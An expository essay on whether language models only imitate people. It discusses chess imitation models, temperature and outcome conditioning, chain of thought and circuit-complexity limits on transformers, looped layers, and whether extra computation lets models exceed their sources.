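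The study attributes the gap to ChatGPT having absorbed far more from the web in pretraining, while the imitation data was perhaps a thousandth of the size of a pretraining set. Pretraining is itself imitation of human text, so on this account most of the ability that the copies lacked came from imitation on a much larger scale. The study therefore does not show that copying can never produce real ability, though it is sometimes cited for that claim. It better supports the conclusion that judges should treat a fluent, well-organized answer as weak evidence of ability, whether they are trying to show that models are clever or that they only imitate.

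A similar thing happens in chess. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess model trained only to predict moves, along with 14 versions of it, each fine-tuned on the games of one current or historical top player. Thirteen of the 14 versions predicted their player's moves better than the original model did, by at most 3.2 percentage points. Their playing strength stayed within 40 rating points of the original's.

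### Removing errors

All of these copies were weaker than their sources or about as strong. A copy can also outperform its sources without taking more time per answer. The simplest way is to lower the sampling temperature, which works like a vote among the sources.

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to two groups of chess players, all of whom find the best move 40% of the time. The other 60% is spread evenly over six blunders in one group and all goes to the same blunder in the other.

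| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered blunders | Chance of the best move, shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature therefore removes people's slips but reinforces their misconceptions, and the copy cannot distinguish the two from frequencies alone.

Zhang and colleagues proved that even a single source can be enough. Take a player who picks a legal move at random a fraction ρ of the time and otherwise plays the best move. With m legal moves, the probabilities are

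P(best move) = (1 − ρ) + ρ/m

P(any other move) = ρ/m

With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, this terrible player chooses the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. The best move is still the most likely, so a perfect copy of the player never makes a mistake at temperature zero. Real players' mistakes are not random in this way, so the experiments matter.

In those experiments, lowering the temperature improved play, but unevenly. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the network with a rating cap of 1000 had played against Stockfish's weakest setting, and used Stockfish to judge the network's moves. Going from ordinary sampling to a temperature near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. The difference was small in many positions but exceeded five points in a few, presumably where a weak player is likely to make a losing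 mistake. The network's choice matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%, so the most popular move among weak players still differed from Stockfish's in about seven positions out of ten.

The researchers also suggest why the network with a cap of 1500 did not improve on its sources. A player rated 1000 may be something like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 by more than slips, because the stronger player knows things the weaker one doesn't. Consistent with this, players' choices in common positions varied less in the data with the higher cap. That measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position occurs only once.

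Better sources helped more than voting did at this level. *CHSM8* reports a 200-game match against the network with the 1500 cap, in which both sides always played their most likely legal move. The newer model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7, a difference of about 363 rating points. Its developers expected a large gap because the older network's sources were so weak. Both models learned by prediction alone, so the result is consistent with imitation producing strong play, but it doesn't show that either model played much better than the people it learned from.

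### Asking for a win

A user can also get better play out of a copy by stating the result in advance, as in the case of a transcript that begins with "White wins". A good predictor then has to give the moves that people make in games that White goes on to win. By Bayes' rule,

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

Suppose players with White choose move A 70% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose move B 30% of the time and win 80% of those games. They win 52% of all games. Among the games they win, the share with move B is 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.52, or 46%. A copy that samples its moves from those won games would win about 58% of the time, if everything else stayed the same, compared with the players' 52%. This requires a label for each game's result but no extra computation. The Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, similarly learns from recorded actions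 labeled with the reward that followed, and the user then asks for a high reward.

Zhang and colleagues' networks could not have used the trick directly, because their transcripts put the result at the end. A more serious weakness is that "White wins" is also evidence that Black played badly, so the predictor may choose moves that work only against a poor opponent. Where luck matters, the trick can produce terrible advice. People who suddenly became rich are more likely than others to have bought lottery tickets, so a model asked to continue the diary of someone who is about to become rich might well have them buy one.

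The example also makes Patel's claim about continuity more precise. If a developer has the copy play new games, keeps the ones it wins and trains it to predict those, the share of move B rises from 46% to 63%, and a second round raises it to 77%. Each round is ordinary next-token prediction, but the model is now imitating its own winning games. This is already a simple form of reinforcement learning with a verifier.

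### Pooling what many people know

Neither voting nor asking for a win adds knowledge that all the sources lack. Pooling what different sources know comes closer. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments with fictional facts, one set of simulated experts each knew only 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about the areas they knew. With enough of these experts, the model answered almost every question correctly. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more often about subjects they knew nothing about. Nobody has measured how well people on the internet keep to subjects they know, and it's easy to think of subjects where they don't.

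*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a version with real chess players. Its developers fine-tuned separate networks on the games of individual grandmasters and added a component that chooses which to use. The combination raised the original model's score against Stockfish's level 0 by 15 points, while the best single network raised it by 11.5. It also beat systems of the same size whose parts had learned from randomly shuffled games, so some of the gain must have come from differences between the players. Every fine-tuned network was stronger than the model it started from, unlike the versions of *CHSM8*. The two projects used different starting models and tests, and it isn't clear which result is more typical. The combined system outplayed networks that imitate grandmasters, which is much easier than outplaying the grandmasters themselves.

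Combining facts from different experts, as in the question about a person's country of birth, was harder for the models. Abreu and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could answer, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording the training text in varied ways raised this to 37%. The model had learned the individual facts, since it answered questions about them almost perfectly.

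When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. The town's name was then in the text, so the second step was an ordinary question about a single fact. The model already had the knowledge, but it could not use much of it until it could write out the intermediate fact.

### What is left of the premises

Premise 1 is the objective claim again, true of pretraining but not of training with a verifier.

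Premise 2 describes an ideal that no real network reaches, and it is vaguer than it looks. After about move 15, nearly every chess position is new, so there are no human frequencies to match. The network has to generalize from other positions, and its moves depend on how it does that as well as on what people played. Even where the frequencies exist, a user who lowers the temperature no longer samples from the human distribution.

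Premise 3 does not distinguish what people have written from what people can do. Patel, summarizing Sutton's side, suggests that a model trained on text from 1900 could not come up with relativity. That may be true, but a person who had learned from the science of 1900 did come up with it, so a model that reproduced everything people can do could too. The prediction follows only if the model is limited to what people had already written down, which is a much stronger assumption. The premise also does not account for text whose content no person could have produced unaided, such as the games of chess engines.

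The argument depends most on premise 4, the premise with the least support. The abstract of *Reasoning beyond Imitating Human Language*, a doctoral thesis, contrasts with Sutton. It accepts that models learn to imitate the recorded outcomes of human reasoning and not the process, and attributes their trouble with planning and exploration to this. But its remedies keep the language model and add something around or after it, such as a search through possible plans that can backtrack from a wrong step. With that search, a 33-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4 at generating plans.

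Zhang and colleagues proved a narrower limit that still holds for a model that exactly copies equal contributors and is sampled with its probabilities unchanged. Some methods get around this limit without extra computation, but their known gains are modest. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework. If a model solved a problem that no person had been able to solve, its success would need a further explanation.

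## How the computation spent on an answer can vary

Writing down a town's name before naming the country gave Abreu and colleagues' model extra forward passes as well as a useful fact in the text. To judge what these passes contribute, we need to know what they make possible and what determines how many there are.

Dynamic allocation gives a hard problem more computation than an easy one of the same length. Other methods increase computation by the same factor whether the problem is easy or hard. Doubling the number of layers in a model roughly doubles the work for every token, and always sampling 16 answers and taking a vote uses 16 times as much computation on every question.

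Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, also distinguish a problem's length from its difficulty. A long string of one repeated letter needs hardly any reasoning, while a short logic puzzle may need many steps. They argue that more training data alone can't prepare a model for every case, because someone can always pose a problem that needs more steps than any in the data. The model has to be able to extend its reasoning for such a problem.

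The designer sets the amount of computation by choosing how many layers to build, and the user sets it by picking a "high effort" mode. A program outside the model can also set it for each question. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. The amount also depends on when the model produces the token that ends its chain of thought. In practice, several of these work together, as when a user sets a maximum and the model stops below it.

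### Layers and serial steps

A hundred people can count a pile of ballots much faster than one person can, but they can't speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. The hunt's steps are serial, meaning that each needs the result of the one before.

A forward pass does many operations in parallel but only a limited number in series. Within a layer, the model computes all positions at the same time, using the results of the layer below. A result from layer 10 can feed into layer 11 but can't go back to layer 9, so in a network with L layers, a chain of dependent operations can pass through at most L layers. Making each layer wider adds parallel work but doesn't lengthen the chain.

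Writing a token gets around this, because the next pass takes that token as input at the bottom layer. If the model writes T tokens before it answers, the longest possible chain grows from L layers to about L × (T + 1). With 80 layers and 1,000 written tokens, it grows from 80 layers to about 80,000.

Extra tokens help only if they carry intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this point to explain why a model in an earlier experiment did no better when it wrote a row of dots before its answer than when it answered directly. The dots added forward passes, but a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so no intermediate result returned to the bottom layer.

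### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the third cup. Someone swaps the cups two at a time, and the model has to output the ball's final position.

| Swap | Places swapped | Ball is now in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | 3 |
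| 8 | 2 and 3 | 2 |

A network that handled one swap per layer could handle only as many swaps as it has layers. With six layers, it would stop after the sixth swap and answer "3", although the correct answer is "2".

The network could finish in fewer steps by combining swaps. The first two swaps together move whatever is in place 1 to place 5, whatever is in 5 to 3, and whatever is in 3 to 1. One round can combine all the neighboring pairs at once, which turns eight swaps into four rearrangements. A second round turns four into two, and a third leaves a single rearrangement that gives the answer. For n swaps this takes about log₂ n rounds, or 10 for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve problems of this kind.

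A network with a fixed number of layers can still track only a limited number of swaps, but that limit is much higher than one per layer. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer network could in principle track about a million swaps in a single pass.

The example needs at least five cups. With two cups, the ball is back where it started whenever the number of swaps is even, and the network can count swaps in parallel without regard to their order. Three and four cups have more complicated shortcuts. For five or more, nobody knows a shortcut that works with a fixed number of layers however many swaps there are. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that this version is as hard as any problem in its class, since all the others can be converted into it.

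A written chain makes the task simple. After each swap, the model writes the ball's new place: 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2. Each step is the same small computation, using only the last number and the next swap. A thousand swaps take a thousand such steps, but the network needs no extra layers.

The model still has to keep its place in the list. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses a version in which the model writes out the positions of all five objects after every swap. To make the task harder, some of its test lists have a 90% chance at each step of repeating the previous swap. These lists contain long runs of identical swaps, and a model that loses count during a run will apply the next different swap at the wrong step.

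Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on the five-item task, giving them a list of rearrangements to combine. Without written steps, the networks' accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five places. With written steps, they solved the task. Because the written steps also gave the networks more information during training, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back in. This group couldn't solve the task well either. Training on the right intermediate results was not enough, and the network also had to be able to use each one in the next step.

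Many other tasks have the same structure. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives as examples following a program that swaps entries in a list and following a story in which people trade coins. It also proves that following a chess game is as hard as following five cups if the record gives only the squares each piece moves from and to. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

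*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cautions that the theoretical limit concerns inputs of unlimited length and doesn't establish why models make errors on short ones. Networks often fail on lists of swaps far shorter than their number of layers would allow, probably because training didn't find the method of combining swaps in pairs.

### What the theorems prove

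Computer scientists describe limits of this kind with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that turns input bits into an answer. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from the input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, and each gate can read any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits can use a gate that outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

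P, the larger class, contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how the two classes relate to transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. In the table, the number of layers is fixed and n is the length of the input.

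| Written steps before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states, including the five cups; nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can calculate |

The result in the first row assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and connects the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

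Li and colleagues explain that a few written steps add very little. Suppose a model writes 10 tokens, each either 0 or 1. There are 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check all of them at the same time and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. If the number of steps grows only as log n, where n is the length of the input, the number of possible chains grows only as a power of n, and a TC0 circuit can be large enough to check them all. With n steps there are 2ⁿ chains, which is too many for a TC0 circuit to check this way.

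For longer chains, the main result comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They compare the transformer with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. If t is the number of steps, part of their result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

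The left term is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and the middle term is the set that some transformer can solve with t written steps. So a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t written steps, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer with a moderate slowdown. If t is a power of n, both ends of the formula describe polynomial time, so transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

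The transformer has no tape, so in the proof it writes down each change the Turing machine makes. To find out what is in a cell, it looks back to the machine's last visit to that cell and reads what the machine wrote there.

This half of the proof makes several assumptions about the network. Its attention can give equal weight to some earlier positions and none to the rest, whereas real attention spreads its weight more smoothly. Each position attends only to the positions before it, not to itself. The step that rescales the network's internal numbers is also slightly more flexible than usual. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

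Li and colleagues prove a similar result from different assumptions. Their transformer computes with numbers of fixed precision, like the 16-bit or 32-bit numbers in real models, but the size of each layer may grow with log n. They show that a transformer with T written steps can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing the value of one gate at each step. However, their theorem allows a different network for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer is a single network that handles all lengths, as a real model is, but its precision is less realistic.

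In nearly all of these theorems, the number of written steps depends only on the length of the input. Two problems of the same length get the same number, even if one is much harder. Unlimited computation is the exception. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the transformer then stops when it produces a special token, since the number of steps isn't given in advance. No formula could always give this number, because no general method can tell how long an arbitrary program will run. Most of the theory therefore shows the value of more serial steps, but little of it covers adjusting their number to each problem's difficulty.

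### Whether the classes really differ

The five-cup problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with log n. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes are equal, a transformer with a fixed number of layers could in principle track five cups through any number of swaps in one pass. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues pointed out that nobody had proved that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0.

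AI systems settled many old questions in this field during 2026, so older papers' statements about what is unproved need checking. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described a burst of new AI proofs in late November, including proofs of VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP) and of the exact exponent for the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. None of the results in that post separates TC0 from NC1, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, also from November, still calls the separation a conjecture.

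*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that P versus NP was also open on December 3. Aaronson thinks a proof that P ≠ NP is not far off, while Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect one soon. Such a proof would not settle the question about the cups, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P.

Written steps provably let a transformer with fixed-precision numbers solve more problems, and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture. Li and colleagues prove that when such a transformer answers in one pass, it is limited to an even smaller class, AC0, whose circuits lack the majority gate. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. This is like working out whether a light is on after someone has flipped the switch many times. A model can solve the problem by writing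 "on" or "off" after every flip.

### Ways of spending more, and when they stop

A chain of thought is only one way to spend more computation on an answer.

| Method | What it spends | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One forward pass per written token | A token that ends the thinking, or a limit |
| Sampling and voting | Several complete answers | A preset number of answers, or a lead that can't be overtaken |
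| Sampling with a verifier | Complete answers and checks | The first answer that passes, or a limit |
| Search with a verifier | Many candidate steps, with a score for each | A complete solution that passes, or a limit |
| Revision | A new draft in each round | Passing tests, the model's own approval, or a limit |
| Repeated layers | Extra runs through the same layers for each token | A preset number, a halting unit, or results that stop changing |

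**Chains of thought.** The token that ends a chain of thought is an ordinary member of the vocabulary, and the model gives it a probability at every step. Even a base model can vary its computation by writing more or less before it stops. If people write longer solutions to harder problems, a model that imitates them will too, and will spend more passes on those problems. Varying the length of the working is therefore compatible with pure imitation. Developers can use further training to change when a model stops.

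Sampling several answers adds computation without adding serial steps. Sixteen answers of 2,000 tokens take 32,000 passes, but no chain of dependent passes is longer than 2,000. Suppose a model has room to follow only 50 of 100 cup swaps and then has to guess. Its guesses would scatter over the five places, so a vote among a thousand of them would not help. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that for problems such as whether two points in a network are connected, a single long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones.

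With a verifier, a program can sample answers until one passes, so harder problems get more computation on average without the program having to estimate their difficulty beforehand. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. A problem that the model solves half the time takes two attempts on average, and one that it solves 1% of the time takes 100. The program needs a limit on attempts, since otherwise it would run forever on a problem that the model can't solve. A vote among 16 answers can also end early, as soon as nine agree.

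**Search.** A search program has the model generate several possible next steps, scores the resulting partial answers and continues from the most promising ones. Suppose a proof has 10 steps and the model generates four options at each. Trying every path would produce over a million candidate proofs. If the program keeps only the best three partial proofs at each stage, it examines at most 120 suggestions. A proof checker such as Lean can reject an invalid step immediately, but it can't tell whether a valid step will help complete the proof. That estimate usually comes from a second network or the model itself, and if it is wrong, the search may discard the right path.

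**Revision.** When a model revises its work, each draft can build on the one before, so revision adds serial steps. In programming, an agent can run the tests, read the error message and change the code until the tests pass. Without a test or other outside information, the process stops when the model accepts its own draft, and any mistake it doesn't notice stays in.

**Effort settings.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users or developers influence how long a reasoning model thinks. Some settings have levels such as "low" and "high", which make shorter or longer chains more likely, and others set a maximum number of tokens. The model still ends most chains itself. If it reaches the maximum first, it may have to answer before finishing its working, and do all the remaining cup swaps in a single pass. The length of a chain therefore depends on both the setting and the model, and a higher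 setting doesn't by itself show that a problem is harder.

### Repeating layers

A network can also take more serial steps without writing anything, by running the same layers again. In 2016, Alex Graves, then at Google DeepMind, proposed adaptive computation time, a way for a network to learn how many times to repeat the layers. After each repetition, a small component called a halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches almost 1.

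Suppose the halting unit produces 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.4. The total is 0.7 after two repetitions, so the network continues, and 1.1 after three, so it stops. Its final result is an average of the three intermediate results, weighted by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last weight is reduced from 0.4 so that the weights add up to 1.

A network trained only for accuracy would have little reason to stop early, so Graves added a charge for time:

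total loss = prediction loss + τ × (number of repetitions + last weight)

In the example, the penalty is 3.3τ. The designer chooses the weight τ, and during training the network learns where extra repetitions reduce the prediction loss by more than they add to the penalty. When Graves applied the method to Wikipedia text, the network used more repetitions at the spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict. However, this hardly improved its predictions.

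Researchers returned to the idea with larger language models. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues released a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. The middle four can repeat, and with 32 repetitions a token passes through the equivalent of 132 layers. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so a user can choose it when running the model. A program can also stop the repetitions early for a token when another one barely changes the model's probabilities. The Ouro models, from the same year, have a trained exit gate that determines when to stop, as Graves's halting unit did.

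Repeating layers avoids a bottleneck in written chains of reasoning. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 can carry at most 17 bits, while the network's internal state is a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries. Farid, Bratulić and colleagues argue in *Latent Imagination Thinking* that a model that writes everything out has to use the same tokens both to work out the solution and to produce plausible text. They train a network to refine an internal state instead, and report that on hard Sudoku puzzles it benefits more reliably from extra steps than competing methods do. The disadvantage is that an internal state is harder for people to read than a written chain.

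Extra repetitions don't guarantee that a network will learn to use them. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tests transformers on the same five-item tracking problem as the cups. Ordinary transformers with two and six layers, and a looped transformer with one repetition for every eight symbols, got at most 14.4% of the 40-symbol strings exactly right, although they had trained on strings of that length. A looped transformer with one repetition per symbol has enough serial steps for the task, but it still made mistakes. These networks served as comparisons for the paper's own method, so more effort spent training them might improve their results.

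### Universal computation without training

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that a network with random parameters, which has not been trained on any text, can run any computer program if its outputs are chained together in the right way.

The proof uses a very simple computer called a Lag system, whose memory is a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. One particular Lag system, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, can simulate every other computer. All but 14 of its rules add a single symbol. The 14 that add two let the string grow, which is necessary because a universal computer can't have a fixed limit on its memory.

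A language model can carry out the rules. An outside program shows it two symbols, and the model produces one or two symbols followed by a token that means "stop". The program adds the new symbols, without the stop token, to the end of the string and moves along by one symbol. Each step of any calculation uses one of the 1,857 rules, so if the model gets them all right at temperature zero, it will make every step of every possible calculation correctly. Checking those 1,857 rules is therefore enough to prove a claim about unlimited computation.

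Lewandowski and colleagues wrote a prompt that gives Meta's trained model Llama 4 all the rules. They improved the wording by automated trial and error until the model applied every rule correctly.

The untrained networks can't read a prompt, so the researchers trained a codebook. It translates each symbol into a list of numbers for the random network and translates the network's output back into symbols. Training changed only the codebook, not the network's random parameters. The researchers tried three types of network, with 30 random starting points each. With lists of 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that gave correct results for all 1,857 rules, sometimes after only about 1,000 rounds of training.

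The codebook has 64 numbers for each of the 249 symbols and the stop token, 16,000 in all, and the researchers could adjust every one to satisfy 1,857 rules. The network combines each pair of symbols, but training the codebook makes the combinations useful. The outside program also supplies unlimited memory, which ordinary decoding within a fixed context window doesn't have. The input must also contain the program to be run, so to make the random network sort a list, someone must first write a sorting program and translate it into the Lag system's symbols.

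Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", meaning how easily a user can get it to carry out a desired computation, but doesn't give the model its computational power. They also argue that a trained model's failure at a task doesn't reveal a limit on what it could compute, because some prompt would make it succeed. That is true in principle, but if the prompt has to spell out the whole method, most of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

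A proof about what a network can express therefore can't show that a trained model does more than imitate. The random network can't answer a simple question in English, even though it can run any program. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem likewise shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that any form of training would find them. Extra serial steps also help an imitator. A model that had only learned to copy people's notes on the cup game would write one line per swap, as they do, and would find the ball in cases where a single pass fails.

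## The argument that variable computation adds something beyond imitation

Extra computation can help even a model that only imitates, as it does in the cup game. On the added-computation account, a model with variable time also gets results that copying doesn't explain. The argument can start from Yudkowsky's remark, in his essay on predictors and imitators, that people spend hours or days on much of the text they publish, while GPT-4 had to predict it in 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got". Yudkowsky used this to show how demanding prediction is, but it also raises the question of what a model could do with that much time.

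The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Published text leaves out most of the work behind it.
2. A single forward pass has too few serial steps to redo that work.
3. A model that can vary its computation can do the work in its chain of thought.
4. The chains it then writes are longer than any it has read, or different from them.
5. Training and search keep a chain because it succeeds, whether or not it resembles human text.
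6. Therefore imitation doesn't explain the result.

### What the finished page leaves out

Suppose a mathematician spends three weeks on a proof, abandons four approaches and publishes half a page that begins by defining an odd-looking function. The rest is routine algebra, and a good network can predict most of it from the preceding lines. The function took three weeks to find, but the network gets only a few passes to predict it, and the published proof leaves out the abandoned approaches.

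Training still rewards the network for giving the right function a higher probability, so it learns whatever methods fit in one forward pass, such as recalling similar proofs or guessing a likely form. Imitating finished work is probably a poor way to learn how to do the work. When asked for a new proof, the resulting base model may open with a confident definition that no reasoning supports, because such definitions appear in its training text without visible reasons.

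Some text does record false starts. People work out problems together in forum threads, and a program's revision history shows what its writers tried and removed. Developers look for such material for mid-training. So premise 1 holds as long as it says "most", but a base model has been trained on enough examples of people working through problems to imitate the general manner.

The theorems about serial steps support premise 2 for problems with no parallel shortcut, like the five cups. Nobody knows how much of a mathematician's three weeks is like that. Some of it is trying unrelated ideas, which several people could do at once. For premise 3, the theorems show that a network that writes out enough steps could do the work, but they don't show that training will produce such a network.

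It is easy to show that the chains are longer than the working people publish. Nvidia let its model write up to 64,000 tokens on one problem, about the length of a short novel, and hardly anyone publishes that much for a single exercise. Showing that the chains are different is harder, because being new text isn't enough; almost any long text is one nobody has written before. The premise requires patterns of reasoning that people don't use, and only studying the chains can show whether they contain any.

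Premise 5 is true of reinforcement learning with a verifier and of a program that samples answers until one passes a check, but not of a base model that writes out its steps only because it was prompted to. How much the argument proves therefore depends on how the model uses its extra time.

### More time, selection and control

The most modest claim is that a model with more time can take more of the steps it learned from people. This is enough to explain the cup game, and it is compatible with nearly all of the imitation account.

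A stronger claim concerns selection among attempts. If a program samples answers until one passes a check, the probability of each passing answer becomes

P(answer, given that it passes) = P(answer) / P(any answer passes)

The arithmetic is the same as when we ask a chess model for a win, except that a real check replaces the label on the game. Selection can only keep answers the imitator could have produced unaided, but it can make a very rare answer common.

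The size of the effect depends on whether each step can be checked or only the finished work. An imitator that picks the right next step of a proof one time in ten will get a 20-step proof right in one attempt out of 10²⁰, which in practice means never. If something could confirm that each step was right before the next began, the imitator would need ten tries per step on average, or 200 altogether. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads to the theorem, so real searches fall somewhere between those two figures.

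Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, said in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), "There's no search in a pure LLM [large language model]." Some systems generate many candidates and use a separate network to pick the best. LeCun treats this selection as an addition to the model and no longer counts such systems as pure. By this definition, the imitation account could be right about pure language models and have no bearing on what the larger systems can do.

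The strongest claim is that a model can learn to control its own computation by judging when to continue, when to go back and when to stop. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working, a successful approach works within 1,000 tokens, and a dead end takes 20,000 tokens if followed to its end. A model that follows every approach to its end will go through four dead ends on average and use 81,000 tokens in total. A model that drops each approach after 1,000 tokens will use 5,000 on average. Both models can take the same kinds of steps, but the second uses about one-sixteenth as many tokens because it abandons dead ends sooner.

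Training can improve this kind of judgment. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes small models, one with 1.5 billion parameters, that were trained to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The results suggest that a model trained this way starts a check where it detects a possible error, and makes fewer redundant or "fake" checks. A model can easily pick up the phrase "let me check that" from people's writing and produce it where nothing needs checking, but the phrase is more useful where a check is needed.

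Control is also the hardest of these abilities to explain as imitation. People seldom write down how they judge when to give up, and the right time to give up depends on the solver's strengths. A model that is fast at algebra and weak at geometry should persist at different points from the people it learned from, so copying their timing perfectly would work badly for it.

### A division that nobody has done before

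The main reply is that the model may still be copying each step. A pupil who knows long division can divide a random 40-digit number by 7,318. Almost certainly nobody has done that calculation before, so no text contains the answer, but the pupil learned every step from a teacher. Perhaps a reasoning model also reaches new answers through a long series of steps it has copied.

The pupil's case supports two of the five claims about imitation, namely that the pupil uses the teacher's process and that the method came from human examples. It does not support the ceiling claim, because the pupil has found out something nobody knew and, with enough paper, could do any division. Someone who calls this "only" imitation is right about where the method came from, but wrong if they mean that the results can't be new.

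The reply also applies to far too much, because we can divide almost any discovery into steps small enough to call each one a copy. The Lag system that Lewandowski and colleagues used has 1,857 rules and can run any program. The rules of logic that mathematicians rely on would fit on a page or two, and a model that had copied them could in principle reach every theorem that follows from a given set of axioms, including theorems no person will ever find.

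The rules of logic don't determine which rule to apply next. Long division is a misleading example because its method fixes every step, while in a search for a proof most valid steps lead nowhere. So the disagreement is about how a model learned to choose its steps. People write down advice on choosing, such as trying small cases first, and a model could easily learn both from that advice and from a verifier that passes some of its attempts and fails others. The source claim is false of any choices learned from the verifier, but true of any learned from the advice, which extra time lets the model apply over more steps.

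### A thousand years for an average mathematician

A thought experiment separates what time contributes from what copying contributes. In it, a program faithfully copies an average research mathematician. The program does whatever the mathematician would do in any situation, including learning from experience, and it works for a thousand years without aging. At a thousand times human speed, that would take one year. The program is an imitator in its objective, outputs, process and the source of everything it started with.

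The ceiling claim is very hard to believe of this program. Average research mathematicians already prove new theorems, usually small ones, and the copy has 25 forty-year careers in a row without forgetting what it learned in the earlier ones. Suppose the mathematician has a 1% chance of solving some open problem in any given year. Then

P(solved within T years) = 1 − 0.99ᵀ

The chance is 33% over a forty-year career and more than 99.99% over a thousand years.

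The constant 1% is generous, because someone who is stuck often goes back to the same few ideas. If the mathematician has 20 ideas and none works, year 900 will add no more than year 30 did. The copy will far outdo the original only if it keeps having new ideas, which is why the experiment lets it learn. A thousand separate copies working for a year each would be much less impressive, because they would mostly have the same ideas and couldn't build on each other's results unless they exchanged them.

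A run of one week and a run of a thousand years get exactly the same thing from imitation, so any difference in what they prove comes from the time. Time isn't enough by itself, though, since a faithful copy of a parrot would prove nothing in a thousand years. So imitation alone doesn't explain the result. This doesn't show that imitation explains none of it, but it is enough to refute the ceiling claim.

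A language model differs from this copy because it learned from the mathematician's papers rather than from their day-to-day work. Critics have also argued that its long runs are likely to go wrong and that it may not be able to keep learning during them.

### Whether errors pile up

More steps mean more chances to make a mistake. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a set of lecture slides, concludes from this that language models which produce one token after another "are doomed". If e is the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, then for an answer of n tokens

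P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

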